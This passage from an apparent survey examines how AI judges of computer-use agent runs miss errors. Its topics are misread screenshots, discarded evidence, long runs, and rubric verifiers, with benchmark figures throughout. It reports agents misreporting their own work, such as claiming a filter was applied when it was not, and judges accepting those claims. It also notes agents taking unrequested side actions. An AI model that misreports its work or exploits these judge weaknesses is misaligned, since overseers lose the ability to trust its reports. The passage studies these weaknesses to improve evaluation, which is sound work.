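One possible explanation is that the model can guess the likely contents of a familiar scene from context, but not a random code. The photograph questions also included answer options, which make guessing easier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context. A better test for judges would change one detail on an ordinary settings page, such as unticking a box that users nearly always tick, and check whether the judge still reports it as ticked.

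### A lost minus sign

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of this size in a working judge, BJudge, which compares several runs of the same task and picks the best. One model first describes what each action changed, using the screenshots from before and after the action, a marker where the agent clicked, and an enlarged crop of that area. A second model then compares these descriptions, along with the first and last screenshots of each run.

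The researchers tested BJudge with ten GPT-5 runs for each OSWorld task. On 159 tasks, some runs succeeded and others failed, so the choice of run mattered. BJudge picked a run that passed OSWorld's state checks in 78.4% of these tasks. The researchers then reviewed the 35 disagreements by hand, concluded that many of the chosen runs were valid solutions the checks did not recognize, and raised the figure to 92.8%. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, they would have missed cases where BJudge and the checks were both wrong. The figure also applies to choosing among ten runs and does not measure how often BJudge would accept a single failed run.

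Twelve failures remained after the review. Four involved agents that wrote code for part of the task and then failed to recognize the result on the screen. The other eight came from incorrect descriptions of the screenshots. In one of these tasks, a user wanted more vibrant colours in a photo, and the agent set the vibrancy to −17.0, which would make them duller. The description gave the value as 17.0.

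Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that zooming had little effect on such errors, which they attribute to the model's difficulty with fine detail in text. The request for more vibrant colours may also have contributed, because it makes a positive number likely, but one example is not enough to establish this. Once the description contained the wrong sign, the second model could have caught the error only from the final screenshot.

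### Cropping and zooming

Fu and colleagues tested how much it helps a model to be able to zoom in on a screenshot several times. Their method, GUI-Lens, first uses text recognition and an element detector to list the labels and controls on the screen with their positions. The model then chooses a region, receives an enlarged crop of it, and either crops again or proposes a click. The same model checks each proposed click in a separate call, and if it rejects the click, the search restarts from the full screen.

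They measured accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of 1,581 requests to click on a particular element in high-resolution screenshots, mostly of professional software.

| Model | Image size the service accepts | Direct click | With GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | about 0.65 megapixels | 7.5% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.21 megapixels | 18.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.81 megapixels | 26.6% | 72.9% |
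| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.07 megapixels | 45.9% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,000 pixels on the longer side | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.24 megapixels | 74.8% | 87.9% |

All six models improved, and the weaker ones improved most. Image size explains only part of the differences between models, since GLM-5.3-Flash received more pixels than four of the others but had the second-lowest score for direct clicks. In a smaller test, Fu and colleagues removed only the cropping, and accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Icons remained harder than text. With GUI-Lens, GPT-5.5 hit 94.2% of the text targets and 77.8% of the icons.

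Zooming can also reduce accuracy if the model commits to the wrong region early. An older method, ZoomClick, enlarges the area around the model's first guess. On OSWorld-G, a test that uses 1920 by 1080 screenshots, ZoomClick lowered the accuracy of all three models that Fu and colleagues tried, in one case from 68.0% to 43.5%. GUI-Lens improved all three, but MiniMax-M3.1 gained only 1.5 points because it already clicked accurately at that resolution.

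These results measure clicking, which is a better-defined task than judging. The request in ScreenSpot-Pro names the element to find. A judge can search in the same way for a setting that the instruction mentions, but an unrequested change could be anywhere on the screen. To find it, the judge would have to inspect every region or already have some indication of where it is.

To inspect the whole image in detail, Vohra and Xu sent each photograph as an overview plus four or nine overlapping tiles, which raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. To save tokens, they also tried sending the tiles only when Claude's first answer was uncertain. This came within 1.4 points of the accuracy of always sending them and used 62% to 70% of the image tokens. The selective method depends on the model signaling when it is uncertain, so a judge that confidently misreads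 a minus sign would not get the tiles.

### Comparing the screen before and after an action

If a judge receives the screenshots from before and after an action, it can look for what changed instead of searching the whole screen. Qian (2026), in *VisCritic*, trained a model to judge single steps in this way. The same encoder processes both screenshots, and the model subtracts one set of patch descriptions from the other. For patch i, the size of the change is

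Mᵢ = ‖Fᵢ(after) − Fᵢ(before)‖,

where F is the list of numbers that describes the patch. The model then gives each patch the weight

αᵢ = exp(Mᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(Mⱼ/β),

where β is a value learned in training that controls how strongly the largest changes dominate. It combines the weighted changes with the action and the instruction to estimate whether the step succeeded.

Qian compared VisCritic with two similar judges, one that worked from text descriptions of the expected change and one that compared raw pixels. On steps from phone and web tasks, VisCritic had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.6%, compared with 70.5% for the pixel judge and 66.2% for the text judge. Its lead over the text judge was largest for changes that are hard to put into words, such as a highlighted button or a switched icon, where VisCritic scored 84.3% and the text judge 58.3%.

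Most of the failed steps in the training data were much more obvious than near misses. Qian created many of them automatically, for example by replacing the second screenshot with one from a different run. A good score on these steps would therefore be weak evidence that the model can catch a wrong digit, and Qian says it may miss a counter changing from "3" to "4". The formula may explain this, because a single digit changes the description of its patch only slightly, while an advertisement that loads at the same moment changes many patches a lot and receives most of the weight.

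BJudge's descriptions also rely on before-and-after comparison. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had the judge select among ten runs by the smaller model GPT-5 Mini. The success rate on OSWorld was 60.2% when the judge used these descriptions and 56.0% when it used screenshots alone. However, with screenshots alone the judge received only five images per run, so part of the difference may come from the missing images.

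Comparing screenshots from before and after an action can reveal an accidental change, such as the bookmarks bar that appeared when an agent pressed the wrong shortcut. It cannot recover a detail that resizing has removed from both screenshots, or reveal a change that affects only a file or a saved setting. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wait three seconds before taking the second screenshot because a page may still be loading.

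Comparing pairs of screenshots also does not help when the agent leaves something out. If the user asked the agent to tick two boxes and it ticked only one, every action had the intended effect, and no pair of screenshots shows a mistake. The same is true if the agent misunderstood the task. In the VS Code run, the number appeared in the field the agent had selected, but that was the wrong field.

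## How the decisive screenshot is missed in a long run

In a run of more than a hundred steps, a wrong detail may be visible in only one or two screenshots, and many of the others can look almost the same. A judge therefore has to find the decisive screenshot before it can read the detail. If one screenshot decides the verdict, and lucky guesses are left aside, the chance that the judge catches the error is

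P(caught) = P(found) × P(read correctly, if found).

If a judge found the right screenshot 60% of the time and then read it correctly 90% of the time, it would catch 54% of such errors. Perfect reading would raise this to 60%, whereas finding the screenshot 90% of the time would raise it to 81%.

### One wrong choice in 120 steps

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to enter 12 receipts into an expense system and charge all of them to a project called Harbour East. The agent needs 120 actions, about ten per receipt. At step 40, while choosing the project for the fourth receipt, it clicks Harbour West, the entry below Harbour East in the menu. The form shows the wrong project until the agent moves on to the fifth receipt at step 41. The run ends on a page that confirms 12 expenses and the correct total but does not list the projects.

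Counting the screen after the last action, the run has 121 screenshots. Only number 41 shows the wrong project in the form.

A judge that receives only the last screenshot, or even the last 15, has no evidence about the projects, and it may well accept the run because the count and the total are right. A judge that receives 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run has about a 40% chance of receiving screenshot 41. A log of the agent's actions would help if it recorded the names of menu entries. If it recorded only pixel positions, it would show only that one click landed slightly lower than the other eleven.

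A judge that receives all 121 screenshots has the decisive one, but it also has eleven nearly identical forms that show the right project. A full-size 1920 by 1080 screenshot takes 2,691 tokens with 28-pixel patches, so the whole run takes about 326,000. The developer may have to shrink the images, which makes the project name harder to read.

A judge that selects screenshots can keep them large because it uses fewer, but it catches the error only if number 41 is among them. It has a good chance of catching it if it selects every completed form, but will probably miss the one with the error if it selects only two or three as examples of the agent's work.

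### The last screenshot or the whole run

In a similar example from *SEAgent*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), a message that a flight to London has been booked does not show whether the agent chose the right date. To measure how much the earlier screenshots help, they had several models judge runs on 339 OSWorld tasks, once from the last screenshot and once from the whole run. OSWorld's state checks supplied the correct verdicts.

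The table shows how many of the accepted and rejected runs had actually succeeded. The figures for rejected runs are calculated from the negative predictive value, the share of rejected runs that had failed.

| Model | Screenshots | Successes among accepted runs | Successes among rejected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | last | 46.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | all | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | last | 41.5% | 13.1% |
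| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | all | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | last | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | all | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| World State Model (7B) | all | 73.9% | 9.5% |

When GPT-4o was given only the last screenshot, more than half of the runs it accepted had failed, compared with about a quarter when it was given the whole run. The open Qwen models, however, got worse with more screenshots. Runs that the 7B model accepted were then hardly more likely to have succeeded than runs it rejected.

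The benefit also depends on the tasks. On AgentRewardBench, which contains web runs, GPT-4o's precision rose only from 68.1% to 72.1%, and the two Qwen models' precision fell from about 64% to about 26%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to too little training on long series of large screenshots. These series probably brought the Qwen models close to their limit of 32,000 tokens. They trained the 7B model further on 860 evaluations that GPT-4o had written of runs in Chrome. The resulting World State Model (last row) nearly matched GPT-4o, so a small model can learn to use a whole run. The comparison does not show whether the original models struggled with the length of the input or its content.

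### Similar screenshots interfere with the verdict

Wan and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of content, using 123 runs that could each be judged from a single screenshot. They selected the runs with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.5. They tested CUAJudge, an existing judge design, running on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The judge read all its images in one model call.

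Both versions of the test included the decisive screenshot. In one, the researchers added other screenshots from the same run, in order. In the other, they added images of unreadable noise that took up the same number of tokens.

The F1 score fell from 68% to 61% as the number of added screenshots grew. With noise images instead, it stayed level up to eight images and then rose. Both versions had the same length, so length alone cannot explain the drop, and the content of the added screenshots must have interfered. It is less clear why noise would improve the score. Wan and colleagues suggest that extra tokens, even meaningless ones, may give the model more room for computation.

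The added screenshots made CUAJudge more willing to accept a run. Its precision fell from 56% to 45%, while its recall rose slightly. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so the published figures imply a recall of about 87% at the start and 95% at the end. The number of accepted failures for each true success is

R × (1/P − 1),

which rose from about 0.68 to about 1.16. CUAJudge thus accepted roughly 70% more failed runs, although its input contained the decisive screenshot every time.

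There are at least two possible reasons. The model may have mixed up details from similar screens, such as by taking the project name from one of the eleven correct expense forms. Or it may have counted the added screenshots as evidence of success, since most of them probably showed an agent acting sensibly. A third version of the test, with readable screenshots from unrelated runs, would help distinguish these explanations.

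The experiment also does not fully separate reading the decisive image from finding it, because the model was not told which image in its input was decisive. The result comes from one judge on one fairly small model. GPT-4o improved when given whole runs, which shows that for some models the additional evidence can outweigh the interference.

### Selecting screenshots by relevance

WebJudge, the judge from *An Illusion of Progress?*, tries to keep the evidence and leave out the rest. It works in three steps.

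First, a model lists the task's key points, which are the requirements the user stated explicitly. The prompt forbids adding any others. The model turns words such as "cheapest" or "latest" into a requirement to use the website's sorting function.

Next, the model looks at each screenshot separately. It describes the image and rates it from 1 to 5 on how well it shows steps or evidence needed for the task. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.

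In the last step, a model receives the task, the key points, the list of actions, and the selected screenshots with the reasons for their ratings, and returns a verdict. Under the prompt's rules, even a small deviation fails the run. For example, a run fails if the user wants products between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0 to $200.

The researchers compared WebJudge with two older designs on runs by six web agents that each attempted 300 tasks. The table shows how often each judge's verdicts matched human labels. It lists Operator, an OpenAI agent, separately because its runs often had more than 100 screenshots.

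| Judge | Screenshots | All agents, GPT-4o | All agents, o4-mini | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | last | 79.4% | 79.5% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| WebVoyager evaluator | all | 73.9% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| WebJudge | selected | 83.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 83.7% |

The WebVoyager averages cover only five agents, because the sixth gave no final answer. As Operator's runs grew longer, agreement fell markedly for both older designs but stayed relatively high for WebJudge, even at 80 steps.

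Besides selection, WebJudge differs from the WebVoyager evaluator in two ways that probably account for some of its lead. It receives the list of actions, and it does not receive the agent's final answer.

The procedure can also discard the evidence of an error. In the expense run, the model would rate screenshot 41 without seeing the other forms. It might give a high score because the image shows a project, or a low score because the image does not show Harbour East. If the score were 2, the only picture of the error would be discarded, and the model that decides the verdict could not retrieve it.

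The judge may still reach the right verdict from the list of actions. For three of the six agents, WebJudge's list includes labels of the elements the agent used, so "Harbour West" could appear there, whereas a log of pixel positions would not contain it.

Unrequested changes are even easier to miss. The key points include only what the user asked for, so a screenshot of an agent publishing something extra may look irrelevant to all of them. Rosset and colleagues select evidence separately for each criterion, which makes it less likely that a requirement is left without evidence, but catching an unrequested change still requires a separate criterion.

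These risks follow from the design, but the agreement figures do not show how often they lead to a wrong verdict. Missing evidence could also cause a judge to reject successful runs. On AgentRewardBench, according to figures quoted by Wan and colleagues, WebJudge with o4-mini had a precision of 82.0% but a recall of 47.8%, meaning it rejected more than half of the successful runs. Its strict prompt may have contributed to this as much as its screenshot selection did.

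### Searching a text version of the run

Wan and colleagues' judge, SeekJudge, first turns the run into text and then goes back to individual screenshots. It divides the work among four agents, which can all run on the same model.

The Condense agent compares the screenshots from before and after each action and describes what changed. The Ground agent uses the earlier screenshot to identify what the action hit, so that "click 128, 453" becomes a click on a named button. Their notes form a timeline with two entries per step.

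The Seek agent reads this timeline. If it needs more evidence, it chooses a screenshot and asks the Analyze agent a specific question about it. The Analyze agent sees only that question and that image, and its answer goes into the Seek agent's notes. The Seek agent must reach a conclusion after at most eight rounds.

The conclusion consists of a class for each step and seven scores for the run, including separate scores for how reliable the evidence of success and the evidence of failure are. Under the scoring prompt, an action on the wrong target is no evidence of success, "even if the action itself was executed flawlessly". A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one, and the verdict depends on whether that score is above or below a fixed threshold.

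No agent receives more than two images at once, so the eleven correct expense forms could not interfere with how an agent reads the wrong one. If the Condense agent wrote "project set to Harbour West" for step 40, the Seek agent could find the error by reading the timeline. If it wrote only "project selected", all twelve entries would look alike, and the Seek agent would need some other reason to check each form, which it could do by asking several questions in a single round.

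An incorrect description, such as the one in BJudge that lost a minus sign, is worse than a vague one because nothing in the text shows that it needs checking. SeekJudge also has to compare two screenshots through text, because its Analyze agent sees only one at a time.

Wan and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing some parts and testing the rest on CUAStepBench, their set of 278 difficult runs with human labels. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the Seek agent and Gemini 3.0 Flash as the Analyze agent.

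| Parts in use | F1, verdict on the run | F1, finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Condense, Ground and the question loop | 74.9% | 45.7% |
| Condense and Ground | 72.6% | 38.7% |
| Condense only | 72.3% | 40.1% |
| Ground only | 67.1% | 34.3% |

The descriptions of what changed mattered most for the verdict. Going back to the screenshots added 2.3 points to the verdict score and 7.0 points to the score for finding wrong steps. Naming the clicked element made little difference once the changes were described.

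These scores say little about near misses, because F1 ignores failed runs that a judge correctly rejects. Wan and colleagues also had a human expert judge the 278 runs, and the expert's scores imply that 145 had succeeded and 133 had failed. A judge that accepted every run would therefore have an F1 score of about 69%. With the same totals, one can work out how many failed runs each judge accepted:

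false positive rate = 145 × R × (1/P − 1) / 133.

| Judge | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 23% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9% | 11% |
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek and Gemini | 64.0% | 90.3% | 74.9% | 55% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2% | 40% |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.6% | 96.4% | 71.3% | 81% |
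| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.0% | 62.1% | 66.7% | 26% |

On the same Qwen model, SeekJudge had a higher F1 score than CUAJudge but accepted about three times as many failed runs. Training a 9B model for the four roles halved its false positive rate, but the rate was still well above CUAJudge's.

Part of this depends on the threshold. SeekJudge produces a continuous score, and a stricter threshold would reject more runs, both successful and failed. When Wan and colleagues varied the threshold for SeekJudge-9B, they found that it could accept more of the successful runs than CUAJudge on Qwen3-VL-8B at the same false positive rate. The trained version therefore separates successes from failures better, but its published threshold favours acceptance. The test may also be harder for SeekJudge than for other judges, because the researchers had kept runs on which an earlier version of SeekJudge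 gave uncertain judgments.

SeekJudge's clearest advantage is its smaller requests. For a run with 52 images, its largest single request was about 12,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge and 48,000 for OS-Themis, another judge made of several agents. If request size continues to grow linearly with the number of images, CUAJudge would reach 128,000 tokens at about 90 images, OS-Themis at 160 and SeekJudge at 700. CUAJudge would then exceed a 128,000-token limit on the expense run, which has 121 screenshots.

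*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for smartphone runs but looks at the end of the run first. A model receives the list of actions and the last three screenshots, and may accept the run only if this evidence proves that every requirement was met. Otherwise, another model describes each step in text, and a judge decides from the descriptions and the same three screenshots. If the judge is unsure, it must name the earlier screenshots it needs. A final model call receives these, joined into one image, and must treat any missing information as a failure.

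In its standard configuration, this judge had an F1 score of 95.9% on 78 runs from SPA-Bench, the smartphone benchmark. On 256 runs from MemGUI-Bench, where most tasks require an agent to remember information from earlier screens, its score was 81.2%. With the same procedure but better models, it scored 93.1% on those 256 runs, at about three times the cost.

### Covered windows and brief states

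On a desktop, a window can hide the evidence even in a screenshot taken at the right moment. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 181 Windows tasks, 78% of which involve more than one application. In one task, the agent has to crop a logo to a square in Paint and email it. Once the email window covers Paint, the screenshots no longer show the picture being edited.

Li and colleagues' judge, which runs on Qwen3-VL-Plus, decides whether the run passed each of about five checkpoints and whether the task succeeded overall. They describe two typical errors without giving counts. False positives occur when the action history suggests success but switching windows has hidden the actual state. False negatives occur when the agent briefly reaches the required state, then minimises the window or switches to another before the screenshot shows it.

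One of the agents made a mistake that could easily lead to the first kind of error. It copied data from Excel to paste into Word, but the switch to Word failed and it pasted the data back into Excel. A list of its intended actions would look correct, so a judge would have to notice which window was active when the agent pasted.

To validate the judge, Li and colleagues compared its labels with those agreed on by two people who reviewed runs of 100 tasks with 518 checkpoints. Cohen's kappa was 0.87 for the checkpoints (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.91) and 0.83 for the final verdicts (0.67 to 0.95). The second interval is wider because there were only 100 verdicts.

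This agreement is strong, but many of the failures were probably easy to recognize. The best agent in the benchmark completed about 20% of the tasks. When Gemini 3 Flash worked from screenshots alone, 71% of its runs on feasible tasks involving several applications failed at least one of the first three checkpoints. If the validation runs were similar, a judge could reject many of them without finding a small error.

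Suppose 20 of the 100 runs had succeeded and the judge had also accepted 20. Chance agreement would then be 68%, and a kappa of 0.83 would mean five or six wrong verdicts. If the sample contained only a few near misses, the judge could have accepted half of them and still reached that score.

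## How the agent's claims and a finished look sway the verdict

A judge can receive the decisive screenshot at full size and still accept a failed run. It usually also receives the agent's own account of the work, which may be wrong. The run may look finished because the agent followed a sensible procedure to the end, even though it made one wrong choice along the way. A judge that checks for certain signs of success can also find them all and miss other problems.

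### Twelve judges on expert-labelled web runs

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The runs cover 351 tasks from five benchmarks, including shopping sites, forums, live websites and office software. For each run, an expert reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. A second expert reviewed some of the runs and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

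The researchers compared twelve judges built on three designs. AER receives the agent's reasoning and actions plus the last screen, either as a screenshot or a written caption. NNetNav receives a text summary of how the page changed over the run. The researchers' own "simplified judge" receives the reasoning and actions plus either the last screenshot or the last accessibility tree, a text list of the page's elements.

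The experts' labels imply that about 295 of the 1,106 test runs succeeded and 811 failed. The false positive rates below are calculated from these totals, in the same way as for SeekJudge.

The table shows eight of the judges and, in the last row, the benchmarks' own rule-based checks.

| Judge | View of the page | Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
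| Simplified | last accessibility tree | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
| Simplified | last screenshot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% |
| Simplified | last screenshot | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 80.3% | 14% |
| AER | caption of last screenshot | GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% | 12% |
| AER | last screenshot | GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
| Simplified | last accessibility tree | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
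| Simplified | last accessibility tree | GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| NNetNav | summary of changes | Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |
| Rule-based checks | – | – | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% |

No judge reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The rule-based checks made fewer such errors but rejected almost half of the successful runs. One check rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of only "Acadia National Park".

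These results are for models from early 2025. WebJudge with o4-mini has since reached a higher precision, but with a much lower recall. The labels are also open to question, because Rosset and colleagues later disputed some of the runs marked as successes.

The false positive rate of 13% probably understates how often the judge accepts failures that are hard to recognize, because most of the failures were probably easy. Rosset and colleagues counted 946 failed runs in the full collection, of which 663 had exceeded the step limit. Such runs usually break off in the middle of the task. In the other 283, the agent stopped by itself. If the test runs had the same mix, and the GPT-4o judge in the first row wrongly accepted only runs that the agent had ended, it accepted about 44% of those failures. The true figure is probably lower, because the judge may have accepted some unfinished runs too.

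### Claims that a judge repeats

One user in AgentRewardBench asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found Cocoa Puffs, added them to the cart and stopped. Its final message correctly stated that the cereal was in the cart. The GPT-4o judge accepted the run, writing that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. The judge added the purchase itself, perhaps because buying an item normally follows putting it in the cart.

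In other runs, the agent's account was wrong and the judge accepted it. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this in its explanation. Another agent opened the second product in the first row when the user wanted the second product in the second row. It described its choice as correct, and a judge without access to the screenshot believed it.

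A fourth error came from a judge that did have the screenshot. The user asked for the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent found the route but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge correctly noted that the travel time was on the screen, but it accepted the run even though the user never received an answer.

Lù and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate four kinds of error, so the cases do not show which kind is most common. A test with GPT-4o mini gives some indication of how much the judges relied on the agent's record. When the model received only the agent's actions and reasoning, its precision was 60.7%. Adding a screenshot of the last page raised it to 64.5%, adding the page's accessibility tree raised it to 61.5%, and adding both raised it to 62.1%. Seeing the page therefore helped little, and both views together helped less than the screenshot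 alone. The test never removed the agent's reasoning while keeping its actions, so it can't show which had more influence.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) calls errors of this kind in multimodal judges "agreement bias". *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) isolates the effect of text more cleanly by keeping the image, question and answer the same and changing only the explanation. An ordinary, plausible explanation shifted the judges' verdicts on average about as much as a text written to persuade them. An agent could therefore mislead a judge without meaning to, by giving a plausible but mistaken account of what it did.

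Judges with access to better evidence can also be swayed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests judges that can run code, query databases and inspect the agent's workspace. The researchers added a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought that the agent might not have finished. This weak hint reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Judges that investigated more were often easier to sway, and simple countermeasures did not work reliably. Because the hint suggested failure, the effect can also produce false negatives.

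Developers have tried to limit such effects through the order of the judge's questions. The simplified judge in AgentRewardBench decides on success first and then answers questions about side effects and loops. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge answers similar questions about possible problems before it decides on success. The researchers expect this order to reduce confirmation bias.

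Developers can also set a rule for which evidence counts for more, but they disagree about what it should be. The judge in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* must treat the record of messages and actions as its primary evidence, and use screenshots only for details the record cannot establish. This has a reasonable basis, because the record includes tool output, which the agent did not write. But the record also includes the agent's own messages. Rosset and colleagues chose the opposite rule, so their judge must go by the screenshot when it contradicts the agent.

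### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues' judge, the Universal Verifier, receives the agent's final answer and the full list of actions. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to find the best men's face wash according to the magazines GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

A model first writes a rubric by turning the instruction into separate criteria, each worth a number of points. For the face wash task, the criteria include identifying the product, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase as far as the agent may go without further permission. The model does not see the agent's run at this stage. In an earlier version, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the criteria became lenient or fitted whatever the agent had done.

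A model that writes criteria in advance can also add unnecessary ones. In a task about finding a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, an early rubric included criteria for ticket prices and web links, which the user had never mentioned. The agent's run scored 5 of 9 points with these criteria and 5 of 6 without them. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with human labels during development.

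Some criteria apply only under a condition. If a user asks what a window seat costs on a particular flight, the price criterion applies only if the flight exists.

A model rates each screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. A screenshot of the magazine article might score 10 for identifying the product and 0 for finding it on Amazon. For each criterion, the judge keeps the most relevant screenshots, typically up to five, and chooses later ones when scores are tied. A model then examines the selected screenshots and writes what they show about the criterion.

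The judge scores the rubric twice, first from the text record of the agent's actions and then with the evidence from the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal a claim that the agent had no basis for. In the face-wash run, the agent copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". Nothing in the text record gives reason to doubt the name, but the screenshots show the right spelling, and the judge deducted a point.

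The judge penalizes claims that contradict a screenshot and claims that have no support in any of them. It also penalizes conclusions that the agent reached without looking at everything it needed, for example if it names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the two divisions. The result is a process score,

process score = points earned / points available,

where both sums include only the criteria that apply.

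A rubric cannot list everything that might go wrong, so the judge makes a separate pass over the run to look for side effects, which are actions that nobody requested. In one case, the user only wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart.

In the last step, the judge decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which is separate from the process score. If a website requires a login that the agent doesn't have, and the agent reports this clearly, the agent can receive full points for its process even though the task failed. The outcome rules also allow small imprecision, such as rounding $5.95 to $6. Rosset and colleagues added such rules after earlier versions failed many runs over trivial points. Whether the judge rejects a near miss therefore depends partly on how serious it considers the error, and the lost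 point for "Caron" may not change the outcome.

For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the procedure takes 65 model calls. It rates every screenshot but discards most of them before the detailed analysis, which could matter in the expense run described earlier. If a single criterion covers the project on all twelve receipts, the procedure keeps only about five of the twelve similar forms. If they all receive the same relevance score, it keeps the later ones and drops number 41, the only screenshot that shows Harbour West. A separate criterion for each receipt would avoid this, as would a higher score for the form with the wrong project.

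Other developers have adopted parts of the design. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) cites Rosset and colleagues for its rubrics, which are also written from the request before scoring begins and separate what the agent achieved from how it worked.

### Fewer false positives, and the role of the model

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own experts labelled 140 runs. Annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites. The table gives the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and Cohen's kappa for the outcome verdicts.

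| Judge | Model | Internal: FPR | FNR | Kappa | Browserbase: FPR | FNR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager evaluator | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

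The Universal Verifier had the lowest false positive rates, 0.01 on the internal set and 0.08 on the Browserbase set. It also rejected about three in ten successful runs in each set. On the internal set, nearly all of its acceptances were correct, but about three in ten of its rejections were wrong. On the Browserbase set, where few runs had succeeded, about 7 of its 19 acceptances were wrong, compared with about 5 of its 87 rejections.

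Rosset and colleagues contrast the Universal Verifier's near-zero false positive rate with rates of at least 45% for the WebVoyager evaluator and at least 22% for WebJudge, but those two judges were using older models. Switching the WebVoyager evaluator to GPT-5.2, with no other change, made it accept far fewer failed runs. However, with the newer model both older judges also rejected more successful runs, whereas the Universal Verifier had a low false positive rate and a moderate false negative rate.

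The Universal Verifier's near-zero false positive rate required GPT-5.2 as well as the verifier's design. When GPT-4o wrote and scored the rubrics, the verifier accepted 36% of the failed runs in the internal set and rejected 12% of the successes. The WebVoyager evaluator, also using GPT-4o, accepted more of the failed runs and rejected 24% of the successes. With o4-mini, the Universal Verifier accepted 15% of the failed runs and rejected 25% of the successes, compared with 22% and 33% for WebJudge. The design therefore reduced both kinds of error when the model stayed the same.

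These rates come from small numbers of runs. The published rates are consistent with 59 failed runs in the internal set and 17 successful runs in the Browserbase set. With those counts, a false positive rate of 0.01 means less than one wrongly accepted run on average, and the false negative rate on the Browserbase runs comes from about five wrong rejections.

### People who changed their minds

Rosset and colleagues built both the judge and the benchmark. The first author developed the judge over 32 experiments, using the internal set to measure its agreement with human labels. The in-house experts labelled the runs in that set using the same principles that guided the judge's design. So a good result on this set partly shows that the judge has learned its developers' view of success.

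The Browserbase annotators were outsiders, but as mentioned earlier, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts after seeing the judge's. For their first verdicts, they had only the task, the run and the judge's rubric without scores. Of the 34 changes, 33 moved to agree with the judge, 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success. The remaining change went against the judge.

The main comparison uses the revised labels. This makes a considerable difference to the judge's results.

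| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs among 106 (calculated) | 29 | 17 |
| Universal Verifier's false positive rate | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Universal Verifier's false negative rate | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Kappa between the Universal Verifier and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

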